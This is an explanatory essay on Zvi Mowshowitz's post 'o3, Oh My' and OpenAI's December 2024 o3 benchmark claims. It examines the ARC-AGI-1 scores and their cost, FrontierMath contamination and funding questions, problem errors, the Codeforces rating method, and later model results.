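# Zvi Mowshowitz's "o3, Oh My" and the benchmark results OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024

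## The o3 announcement and the post that answered it

o3 is a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 20 December 2024. Nobody outside could use it yet, and the announcement consisted mostly of test results. o3 had solved most of a set of visual puzzles designed to be hard for AI. It had solved a quarter of a collection of very difficult mathematics problems on which earlier models had managed 2%, and it had done as well at contest programming as some of the best human competitors. Ten days later, on 30 December, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, published *o3, Oh My*, a long post that gathered other people's reactions and passed judgement on the results one at a time. A few of those people thought o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Mowshowitz thought it almost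 certainly was not, and was very impressed anyway.

### From o1 to o3

A language model writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, and for years companies improved their models mainly by making this training bigger. With o1, which OpenAI previewed on 12 September 2024, the company emphasized reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. The result was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when stuck.

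Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Longer chains of thought and repeated attempts at the same question both increase it. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with both training compute and test-time compute. The company's graphs put compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further step up in accuracy required multiplying the amount of compute.

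The AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, shows how much test-time compute can matter. GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time, solved 12% of the 2024 problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. The model and the problems were the same in all three o1 results, so a reasoning model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how much compute it used, an issue that recurs with o3.

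As for what had changed since o1, the best first-hand statement is short. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a thread that Mowshowitz reproduces that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up the reinforcement learning further. McAleese did not say by how much. (There was no o2, because a mobile phone company already had the name.)

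### The livestream of 20 December 2024

OpenAI presented o3 in the last of twelve daily broadcasts before Christmas. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, kept a minute-by-minute record in *Live blog* (Willison, 2024). He correctly guessed from the broadcast's title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", that there would be no new model to try. The broadcast lasted a little over twenty minutes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mark Chen, who led research, went through the charts. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, then joined them to announce a score the foundation had verified.

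Viewers saw only o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of o3, at work; o3 itself appeared only in charts. o3-mini wrote a program that would send it requests and run the code it returned. The presenters then used that program to have o3-mini write and run a test of itself. Altman said that o3-mini would come out around the end of January and o3 shortly after. Willison noted that nobody on the broadcast said "AGI" except in the name of the benchmark.

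The table combines the figures on those charts with the ones in McAleese's thread.

| Test | What it asks | o3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (semi-private set) | Work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | o1: 32% |
| FrontierMath | Solve unpublished problems that can take a mathematician hours or days | 25.2% | Best earlier model: 2% |
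| Codeforces | Write programs that solve contest problems (the rating works like a chess rating) | 2727 | o1: 1891 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at doctoral level | 87.7% | o1: 78.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults that users reported in open-source software | 71.7% | Best in early December: 55% |
| AIME 2024 | Solve problems from the high-school competition described above | 96.7% | o1: 83.3% |

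ARC Prize tested o3 on ARC-AGI-1 itself. The other five results came from OpenAI.

The last three rows got less attention than the first three, though SWE-bench deserved more. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the best SWE-bench score a year earlier had been 4.4%, compared with o3's 71.7%. SWE-bench is also the test in the table that most resembles paid work. On GPQA Diamond, o1 had already passed the human experts, who averaged about 70%. McAleese added that nobody knew the test's noise ceiling, the highest score one could expect given that some of the official answers may be wrong, so o3's 87.7% might understate the improvement.

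o3's 96.7% on AIME is 29 out of the 30 problems in the two 2024 papers. OpenAI's chart showed 83.3% for o1, but that was the score it had published in September for o1's most common answer out of 64. o1's published score for a single attempt was 74.4%, so the size of the gain depends on how o3 was scored. If o3's score also came from a vote, which seems likely but can't be confirmed from Willison's record, the gain was 13 points. If it came from a single attempt, the gain was 22. The difference hardly matters on GPQA Diamond, where o1 scored 78.0% by vote and 77.3% on a single attempt.

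### The post

Mowshowitz is a former professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* who later worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network of writers and researchers, many of whom have long worried about the dangers of advanced AI. He publishes a weekly newsletter, with separate posts on large events. In the 26 December issue, *AI #96: o3 But Not Yet For Thee*, he called o3 a big deal, said it was "difficult to say given what we know now" how big, and promised a full post. The newsletter Transformer recommended that post on 3 January as a detailed overview.

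The post is a roundup in which Mowshowitz quotes social media messages, sometimes whole exchanges, and comments on them in anything from one line to several paragraphs. The section titles often state his verdict, such as "GPQA Has Fallen", "Codeforces Has Fallen", "AIME Has Fallen", and one saying, in effect, that ARC-AGI-1 had only kind of fallen. The sections vary a lot in how much they argue. The AIME section is a few sentences long. Mowshowitz remembers when the problems were hard, says the result did not surprise him, and adds that o3 does not solve them cheaply. Under Codeforces he quotes one admiring message about o3's rank and repeats a joke of Altman's. On ARC-AGI-1 he works through several objections, and the format works best there because the people he quotes disagree with each other and he has to decide between them.

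Mowshowitz had not used o3. Of the sources he quotes, only ARC Prize and OpenAI's own employees had, and he quotes at least half a dozen of those employees. The post is therefore good evidence of what well-informed people thought in the ten days after the announcement, but it contains almost no independent evidence about the model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, complained that fans were declaring an "AGI moment" over a system they had not experimented with themselves. Mowshowitz quotes this complaint but does not really answer it, replying at length instead to Marcus's other point, about the long wait for GPT-5. He does grant elsewhere in the post that one should not "freak out a lot over something that is not available yet".

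Mowshowitz wrote *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* in April 2025, once he could use the version of o3 that OpenAI released. He expected to use it for most purposes and valued its use of tools, but he worried about how often it made things up, which none of the six tests in the table measures.

The post also argues that safety testing should begin during training. Mowshowitz thanks OpenAI for inviting outside researchers to apply to test o3 and o3-mini before release, but says his expectations had fallen so low that he was happy just to hear OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say that safety testing was now starting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, told Brockman that this was too late, because a model this capable needs continuous safety testing while it is being trained on computers connected to the internet and to people. Mowshowitz urged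 readers to take the warning literally. He put the chance that training o3 in this way had been safe at over 90%, and thought one could reasonably claim over 99%, but not 99.9%. These are rough personal estimates with no calculation behind them, but the argument does not need precise ones, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is reason enough to test earlier. He still regarded malicious users as the main danger at o3's level, and he encouraged safety researchers to apply to test the models.

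Mowshowitz also complained that the traditional press had missed the story. His best example was the *Wall Street Journal*, which ran an article within hours of the broadcast saying that OpenAI's next great leap was behind schedule. He suspected that OpenAI had chosen the Friday before Christmas on purpose, and Altman joked about a "friday before the holidays news dump".

### How o3 worked

OpenAI gave no technical account of o3 with the scores, so outsiders guessed how it worked. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-1, made the most detailed guess in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves one, and the model applies it. This works well unless none of the programs fits the task, which is how Chollet explains why GPT-4o got only 5% on ARC-AGI-1. A system that can handle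 new tasks has to combine old pieces into a new program, and Chollet proposed that o3 does this by search. It would generate many possible chains of thought while a second model rated how promising each one was, then extend the good ones and back out of the bad ones. Chollet compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which explores a tree of possible moves.

The other view was that o3 was o1 with more training. On this view, the model writes one long text, and any searching happens inside that text as the model tries an idea, finds that it fails and tries another. There is no search tree and no second model steering. *o1: A Technical Primer*, on the Alignment Forum, describes o1 this way, as implicit search learned through reinforcement learning. Several people extended the description to o3. One pseudonymous commentator in Mowshowitz's post was "pretty sure" that only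 the training data differed, and Nathan Lambert's *(Voiceover) OpenAI's o3*, for Interconnects, has a chapter on the architecture with the hint "still no tree search".

Chollet's main evidence was that o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on a single puzzle, which he took as a sign that it was searching through an enormous number of paths. But ARC Prize's own figures allow a simpler explanation. The foundation tested o3 on 100 puzzles, and the model used 33.5 million tokens in total with 6 samples per puzzle and 5.7 billion with 1,024. Both work out at about 56,000 tokens per sample, which is what one would expect if the model wrote one long chain of thought each time and OpenAI had it do so 1,024 times per puzzle. Chollet could still be right, since something had to choose among the 1,024 answers, and 56,000 tokens are enough for plenty of backtracking. Still, the token counts can be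 explained without a tree search, and McAleese's description does not mention one.

Mowshowitz left the question open. He called Chollet's account plausible speculation, but also thought it "highly plausible" that o3 was deeply similar to o1, only better, since OpenAI had usually worked that way. The answer affected what to expect next. Chollet concluded from o3 that "architecture is everything" and that further progress would need new ideas. If o3 was o1 with more of the same training, OpenAI already had a method it could repeat. Four months later, after ARC Prize had tested the released model, its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) still described any explanation of o3's performance as speculative.

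### The o3 that the public got

The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was a different model from the one in the December livestream, which has since become known as o3-preview. ARC Prize listed the differences OpenAI had described to it. The released o3 could take in images, while o3-preview handled only text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and use in products. It offered less test-time compute than had been available to o3-preview. OpenAI had also not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, as it had done with o3-preview.

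Every later retest used released o3, which scored well below o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1. Any of the differences between the two could have caused the drop, so it does not prove that OpenAI inflated the December number. The cut in test-time compute alone might be enough to explain it, given how much o1's AIME score changed with the number of attempts. A high score for released o3 would not confirm o3-preview's results either. Retests can show whether customers got the abilities that the December charts had led them to expect, but checking the December scores themselves would require running o3-preview again, and OpenAI never released it.

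## The ARC-AGI-1 score and what it cost

ARC-AGI-1 was the only test in the December charts that someone outside OpenAI ran. Each puzzle has solved examples, usually about three, and at least one unsolved grid. Each example is a pair of grids, up to 30 cells by 30, with each cell in one of ten colours. The solver must work out the rule behind the examples and gets two attempts to apply it to each unsolved grid. In one puzzle that o3-preview failed, the rule was to draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crossed.

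François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one. Solving them takes only knowledge that children usually have by the age of four, such as what counts as an object and how to do simple arithmetic. Two people who tried the private puzzles that ARC Prize uses for its competition scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle.

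Language models had done badly, from GPT-3's 0% in 2020 to GPT-4o's 5% and o1's 32% in 2024. Programs built for the puzzles did far better. ARC Prize notes that plain trial and error over simple rules had scored up to 50% years earlier, and that a combination of many competition entries could now reach 81% on the private puzzles. o3's high score was surprising because o3 is a general-purpose model, and its prompt did little more than tell it to find the common rule.

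o3-preview's two scores came from the same 100 semi-private puzzles, at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose: 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times the compute. The lower score came in under the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and took first place there. The higher one broke the limit and was not eligible.

Multiplying the compute by 172 therefore raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase (172 is about 10 to the power 2.24). It also roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. These two descriptions lead to very different forecasts, and we can't tell from two measurements which is closer. To reach 97%, the lower of the two human scores, o3-preview would have needed about 60 times more compute if every tenfold increase kept adding 5.3 points, but about 40,000 times more if every 172-fold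 increase kept halving the failures.

### What a puzzle cost

Companies charge for language models by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. OpenAI never set a price for o3-preview, so every published cost is a count of tokens multiplied by another model's price. ARC Prize has twice changed the price it uses, which is why the published figures differ so much. In the first two rows of the table, the prices per million tokens are calculated from the cost per puzzle.

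| Price assumed | Per million tokens | Per puzzle, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| o1-pro's price, March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,400 |
| o3-pro's price, December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The last row can be checked by multiplying the larger run's 5.7 billion tokens by $80 per million, which gives $456,000 for 100 puzzles. ARC Prize's first report gave no cost for the 1,024-sample runs, so people estimated it. Willison multiplied the cost of the smaller run on the 400 public puzzles by 172 and got about $1.15 million.

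At o1-pro's price, even the 6-sample run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit it had qualified under. These figures are all based on prices, not on what OpenAI actually spent on the computing, which it has not disclosed. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. At any of the three prices, o3-preview cost at least four times as much per puzzle in the small run and several hundred times as much in the large one.

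Mowshowitz called the compute "at least one big catch" and a practical problem that would shrink as prices fell. He also thought the efficiency standard was harsh, since ten cents a puzzle is far less than it costs to pay a person. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made the same point in his post. She suggested that a general AI system without special training on such puzzles might need to be well beyond human level to solve them that cheaply, since people use a very large brain for minutes on the harder ones.

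### Whether the rich could now buy better AI

Sam Altman remarked after the broadcast that it would be "truly strange" to be able to get "marginally more performance for exponentially more money". Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, expected this to make wealth and power more concentrated. He argued that until o1, Elon Musk and an ordinary customer used AI of the same quality, just as they use the same iPhone and Google search, but that AI had now become more like legal or medical services, where Musk can buy much better quality than other people. Belfield did not think falling prices would help, because a rich company could respond to a lower price by buying more.

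Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, was optimistic. He expected that costs would fall quickly, as they had for earlier models, and that AI would widen opportunity by doing work for far less than people now charge.

Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Krier. He wrote that Musk can pay a hundred times more than other people for medical or financial services, but will get something only 10% better, perhaps 25% better, and quite possibly 10% worse. He thought most people would rarely need an o3 query, and that those who did would mostly be businesses, for which it was cheap. Access to AI would still be far less unequal than access to human experts. He thought the exponentially more money Altman described bought a customer future capabilities a little before prices came down.

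The ARC-AGI-1 figures support Mowshowitz on quality, since spending 172 times as much raised the score only from 75.7% to 87.5%. But his reply doesn't address Belfield's other argument, which is about quantity. Rich companies have trouble turning money into skilled work, because hiring and training good people takes time. A company that can rent as many copies of a capable model as it can pay for no longer has that problem, even if its poorer competitors rent copies that are just as good. Mowshowitz says little about this, and the price cuts he and Krier expected would make it easier to rent many copies.

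### Training on the training set

ARC Prize publishes 400 training puzzles, separate from the ones it uses for testing. OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the training puzzles, or about 300. Gary Marcus said that this, if true, raised serious questions about the announcement, and argued that a true AGI would not need to train on the training set.

Rhythm Garg, an OpenAI researcher, answered that the model was "fully general". He said the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data and that OpenAI had not tuned the final version further for any particular field. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's chief executive for a few days in 2023, asked if anyone on the team had been thinking about ARC-like problems while designing and training o3, and Garg said no.

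Mowshowitz defended OpenAI's decision to train o3 on ARC puzzles. The previous best systems had trained on them too, along with a much larger number of artificial ones, so he thought it was to o3's credit that it had used 300 puzzles and a one-line instruction. The training puzzles were good data, and he saw no reason to leave them out, even for a company with no plans to take the test. People also practise for tests they want to do well on. He granted that solving puzzles unlike anything in the training data would be more impressive. Chollet had tried to make a test that nobody could train for, and Mowshowitz thought it was an excellent try that hadn't worked.

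This is a good answer to Marcus. Chollet and colleagues describe the training puzzles as a way to show test-takers all the basic concepts they will need, so training on them is their intended use. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that Mowshowitz took to be the real one, that OpenAI had made the result look more impressive than it was. The score of an o3-preview trained without the ARC puzzles would help judge that complaint, but ARC Prize said in December that it had not tested such a model. One person in the post claimed that training on ARC explained the whole gain over o1. roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that o3 had also improved on the other tests, which training on three hundred coloured-grid puzzles could hardly have caused. The improvement on those tests makes it likely that some of the gain was real, but it doesn't show how much came from training on ARC.

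The problem has since become harder to avoid. Chollet and colleagues examined the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model from late 2025. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC's displays use for those numbers. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues conclude that familiarity with this type of puzzle now raises models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, but they cannot say by how much, or whether the companies intend it.

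### Larger grids

Mikel Bober-Irizar raised a different doubt, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, which he published under the name anokas, sorts the 400 public puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and struggled above about 512 cells, while o3-preview could handle up to perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, between the two limits, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size will suddenly solve many more puzzles, even if it is only slightly better at finding rules.

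To check whether larger puzzles are simply harder, Bober-Irizar looked at an earlier study in which about ten people had tried each puzzle, and found that their success did not depend on grid size. o3-preview did better than the average person in that study on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

He then took 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a small version of o1, had solved on the first try, and duplicated every row and column. This quadrupled the number of cells but left the rule essentially the same. o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged puzzles. Some of that loss could be chance, because the model doesn't give the same answer every time. The 39 came from 57 puzzles that ARC Prize had recorded o1-mini as solving, and it failed the other 18 when Bober-Irizar tried them again. But chance on that scale would make it fail about a third of the enlarged puzzles, and o1-mini failed about four-fifths.

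The likely cause is how the model receives a puzzle. A person sees a picture, while o3-preview got a long line of digits, row after row. Two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart, and the model has to keep track of which digits belong together. In several of its failures, o3-preview seemed to have found the rule but then skipped a row or drew a grid of the wrong size. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that perception is also a bottleneck for models that take images, so the text format may not be the whole explanation.

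Mowshowitz concluded from this that o3 might do so well mostly because it could hold the whole puzzle "in its head" at once, which "wouldn't be as big a general leap". That seems possible, but the enlarged puzzles are evidence about o1-mini. Bober-Irizar had no access to o3, and the claim about o3-preview rests on how its success varied with grid size. The finding also implies that earlier models reasoned better than their ARC scores suggested. But as Bober-Irizar says, one could reasonably expect an AGI to cope with a large grid, so failures of perception still count against a model.

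### Later scores

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it at three settings for how long the model reasons. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but these were mostly the easier puzzles, and ARC Prize warned against using the 82% figure. The lack of ARC training does not necessarily explain the drop from 75.7% to 53%, since the two models also differed in other ways.

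By then ARC Prize had also published ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but more complex rules. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. In December, Chollet had guessed from early data that o3 might score under 30% on the new test even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95%. The released o3 scored 1.9% at the low setting and 2.9% at the medium one. Chollet's guess was about o3-preview with far more compute, so these results don't strictly test it, but they were much lower than it had led people to expect.

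No other model matched o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for eleven months, until a preview version of Gemini 3 Deep Think did so on 18 November 2025. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives its cost as presumably $44.26 a puzzle. The ordinary Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% that day, about the same as o3-preview with 6 samples, for 49 cents a puzzle. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed o3-preview with 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. ARC Prize, in a message that Willison reproduces, called this a roughly 390-fold gain in efficiency in one year. The foundation was then assuming that o3-preview had cost about $4,500 a puzzle. At the price in its first report the gain would be about 290-fold, and at o1-pro's price nearly 3,000-fold. By any of these estimates, Mowshowitz and Krier were right that the cost would fall quickly.

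ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries from June to November 2026 have the same score, 98.5%. ARC-AGI-2 is nearly at that point too. In December 2024, ARC Prize promised to keep its Grand Prize open until an efficient, open-source system scored 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the results of 4 December 2026. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the winner a year earlier.

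OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. The 100% came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

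ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. o3-preview's higher score cost 172 times as much as its lower one, but GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.2, got its higher score for less money. Its best run cost about $19,000 on the adapted setup and $26,000 on the standard one.

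## The FrontierMath and Codeforces scores

OpenAI ran the FrontierMath and Codeforces tests itself, without an outside check like ARC Prize's, so it matters how much we know about its methods. The company published a detailed account of its Codeforces testing in February 2025. Most of the useful information about FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, the research institute that made the problems but took no part in OpenAI's test.

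### A quarter of the problems

Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because the best models were getting nearly everything right on older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula, that a program can check.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, described three tiers of FrontierMath problems in a message that Mowshowitz reproduces. About 25% of the problems are Tier 1, at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad or a very strong undergraduate. About 50% are Tier 2, which requires a serious graduate-level background. The other 25% are Tier 3, research problems for people with experience in the relevant field.

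Tamay Besiroglu, also of Epoch, pointed out that o3-preview scored 25.2% with a single attempt at each problem. o1-preview had solved about 2% that way, and about 6% when it had eight attempts and needed only one success. Besiroglu's median forecast had been 25% by the end of 2025, with an 80% chance of a score between 14% and 60%, so the result came about a year early. Mowshowitz found it "rather crazy" how many people had thought only weeks before that this level was at least a year away.

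Fields Medalist Terence Tao had predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". He had looked at some of the research-level problems, so o3's score of 25.2% on the whole set did not disprove his prediction.

OpenAI used a version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, so o3-preview's score of 25.2% means it solved about 45. Tier 1 would also have had about 45 problems. A model that solved all of Tier 1 and nothing else would have scored almost exactly the same, so the total alone does not show research-level skill.

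Glazer said that o3-preview had solved problems in all three tiers, though it probably still struggled with the hardest ones in Tier 3. He didn't say how many it had solved in each. The figures for o3-mini are more detailed, but they conflict. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI as saying that o3-mini solved over 32% of all the problems and over 28% of Tier 3, which would mean that the tiers made little difference. But o3-mini did much better on Tier 1 than on the other two when Epoch tested it at a medium setting.

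FrontierMath grades only the answer, so a model can sometimes get credit by computing a few cases, spotting a pattern and guessing the rest, without the argument that the problem's author had in mind. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote a problem for a later and harder tier, said that AI systems had always found numerical shortcuts until one solved it in roughly the way he had. Epoch tries to write problems that resist guessing, and it hired people to look for shortcuts in the harder tier.

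### Who owned the problems

Nat McAleese's thread described ARC and FrontierMath as "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated", meaning that o3 could not have learned the answers in training. Mowshowitz reproduced this without comment. His post relies on Besiroglu and Glazer to explain the FrontierMath result but does not mention that OpenAI had paid their institute to make the problems.

That fact had been public for ten days, though it was easy to miss. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch disclosed it on the day of the livestream, in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper. In the footnote, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support but didn't mention access to the problems.

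In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch was still finalizing the holdout set, so it could not yet have used it to check o3-preview. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, which many of the mathematicians had not known about.

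Epoch also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

I put some weight on Glazer's opinion, since he knew the problems and was open about what Epoch could not confirm. But the agreement covered only training. A company can run a test repeatedly while developing a model and keep the changes that raise the score. The model then improves more on that test than at mathematics in general, even if it never trains on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3.

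Epoch AI later reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that GPT-5.4 Pro, a newer OpenAI model, solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it did not have. On the harder Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the ones Epoch had held out. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's practices, although the held-out groups contained only 53 and 20 problems, and the model was not o3.

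### Why Epoch got 10%

OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for o3, 10% or less, which got much less attention. According to Dataconomy, Mark Chen said at the time that the score above 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".

Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, described this as worse than OpenAI had originally stated, but noted that both the model and the set of problems had changed. Epoch pointed out that its result matched the lower score on OpenAI's chart. Customers who knew to look at that score therefore had a fair idea of what they would get.

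Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's scores were higher than Epoch's. OpenAI may have used more test-time compute or a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code and organizes its work. The scores may also have differed because Epoch tested on a set of 290 problems and OpenAI on a set of 180.

The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Ten percent of 290 is 29 problems. Even if all 29 came from the original 180, released o3 would have scored only 16% on those. (This assumes that Epoch kept nearly all of the original problems in the larger set.)

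Compute and scaffolding look more important. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini and Epoch got 11%, a threefold gap even though both tested a model with the same name. Epoch also limits how many tokens a model can use on each problem. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly running out. Epoch had tested the released o3 under the old limit.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25% in Epoch's tests by September 2025, when GPT-5 was the closest at 24.83%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November, scored 38%. Besiroglu's forecast was therefore about right by Epoch's own measurements. o3-preview reached 25% a year early only if we count what OpenAI could do with its own scaffold and as much computing as it wanted to use. Besiroglu did count that result,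 and it is evidence of what was possible, but it is weaker evidence that people would soon be able to use a model this good.

### Errors in the problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article by henry (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected during its own testing. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

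In its June 2026 correction of FrontierMath, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the first three tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models' scores went up across the board and their rankings stayed similar. Higher scores would be expected, since a model gets no credit for correctly solving a problem whose official answer is wrong.

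o3-preview's 25.2% was therefore probably too low as a measure of its ability, but we can only guess by how much. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems were faulty, or 43%. If the 180 problems that OpenAI used had the same share of errors, about 103 of them were sound. Had all 45 of o3-preview's successes been on sound problems, it would have solved 44% of those. That is the most it could have been, because o3-preview may also have got credit on some faulty problems.

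The errors could also help show whether o3-preview had memorized the official solutions. If it had, it would sometimes have given the same wrong answers as Epoch's mathematicians, and many such matches would be hard to explain any other way. OpenAI could check this if it has kept o3-preview's answers.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 in June 2026, nineteen months after Tao's forecast. Tao had expected the problems to stay difficult for AI for longer than that. If Tier 3 is still about a quarter of the problems, Fable 5 must have solved nearly half of it, even if it got everything else right.

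Scores on Tier 4 have risen sharply too. Besiroglu and Glazer announced the tier the day after the o3 livestream, with a plan for small teams of specialists to spend six weeks on each problem. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% in September 2026, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved.

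Mowshowitz had joked that Tier 5 could be a set of problems that nobody knows how to solve, since "anything on a benchmark inevitably gets solved". Epoch has since made a test much like that. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove them in the proof-checking language Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two.

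### What a Codeforces rating of 2727 means

Codeforces holds live programming contests on its website. Contestants get more points for solving problems quickly, and the site rates them according to whom they beat.

One message in Mowshowitz's post ranked o3's 2727 as equivalent to the 175th best human competitor, and gave 2469 as the rating of the median gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for high-school students. We can use the standard Elo formula, on which Codeforces ratings are roughly based, to see what this difference means. The chance that competitor A finishes above competitor B is

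1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

o3's rating is 258 points above the median gold medallist's, so the formula gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.645)), or about 82%, of beating that medallist in a given contest.

The same message called the result "absolutely superhuman", which is wrong if it means better than the best people. Altman mentioned a colleague with a rating above 3000 and joked that the colleague had a few more months to enjoy being ahead. o3 would have had about a 17% chance of beating someone rated exactly 3000. Mowshowitz does not discuss how OpenAI got a rating for a model that had not entered any of the contests.

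### How OpenAI estimated the rating

OpenAI explained its method in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which gives o3 a rating of 2724, almost the same as in December. OpenAI tested o3 on 12 past contests held between December 2023 and August 2024. All of them took place after o3's training data cutoff, and OpenAI also searched the training data for the problems.

For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs. A learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI submitted up to ten. If any of these passed all the tests, the problem counted as solved.

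OpenAI then had to decide how fast o3 had been. A model can work on every problem at once, so the company gave it the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed submissions. These scores placed o3 in the standings of each contest. OpenAI then calculated which rating would make those 12 placings most likely, given the ratings of the other contestants. It checked that the same method recovered the known ratings of human contestants.

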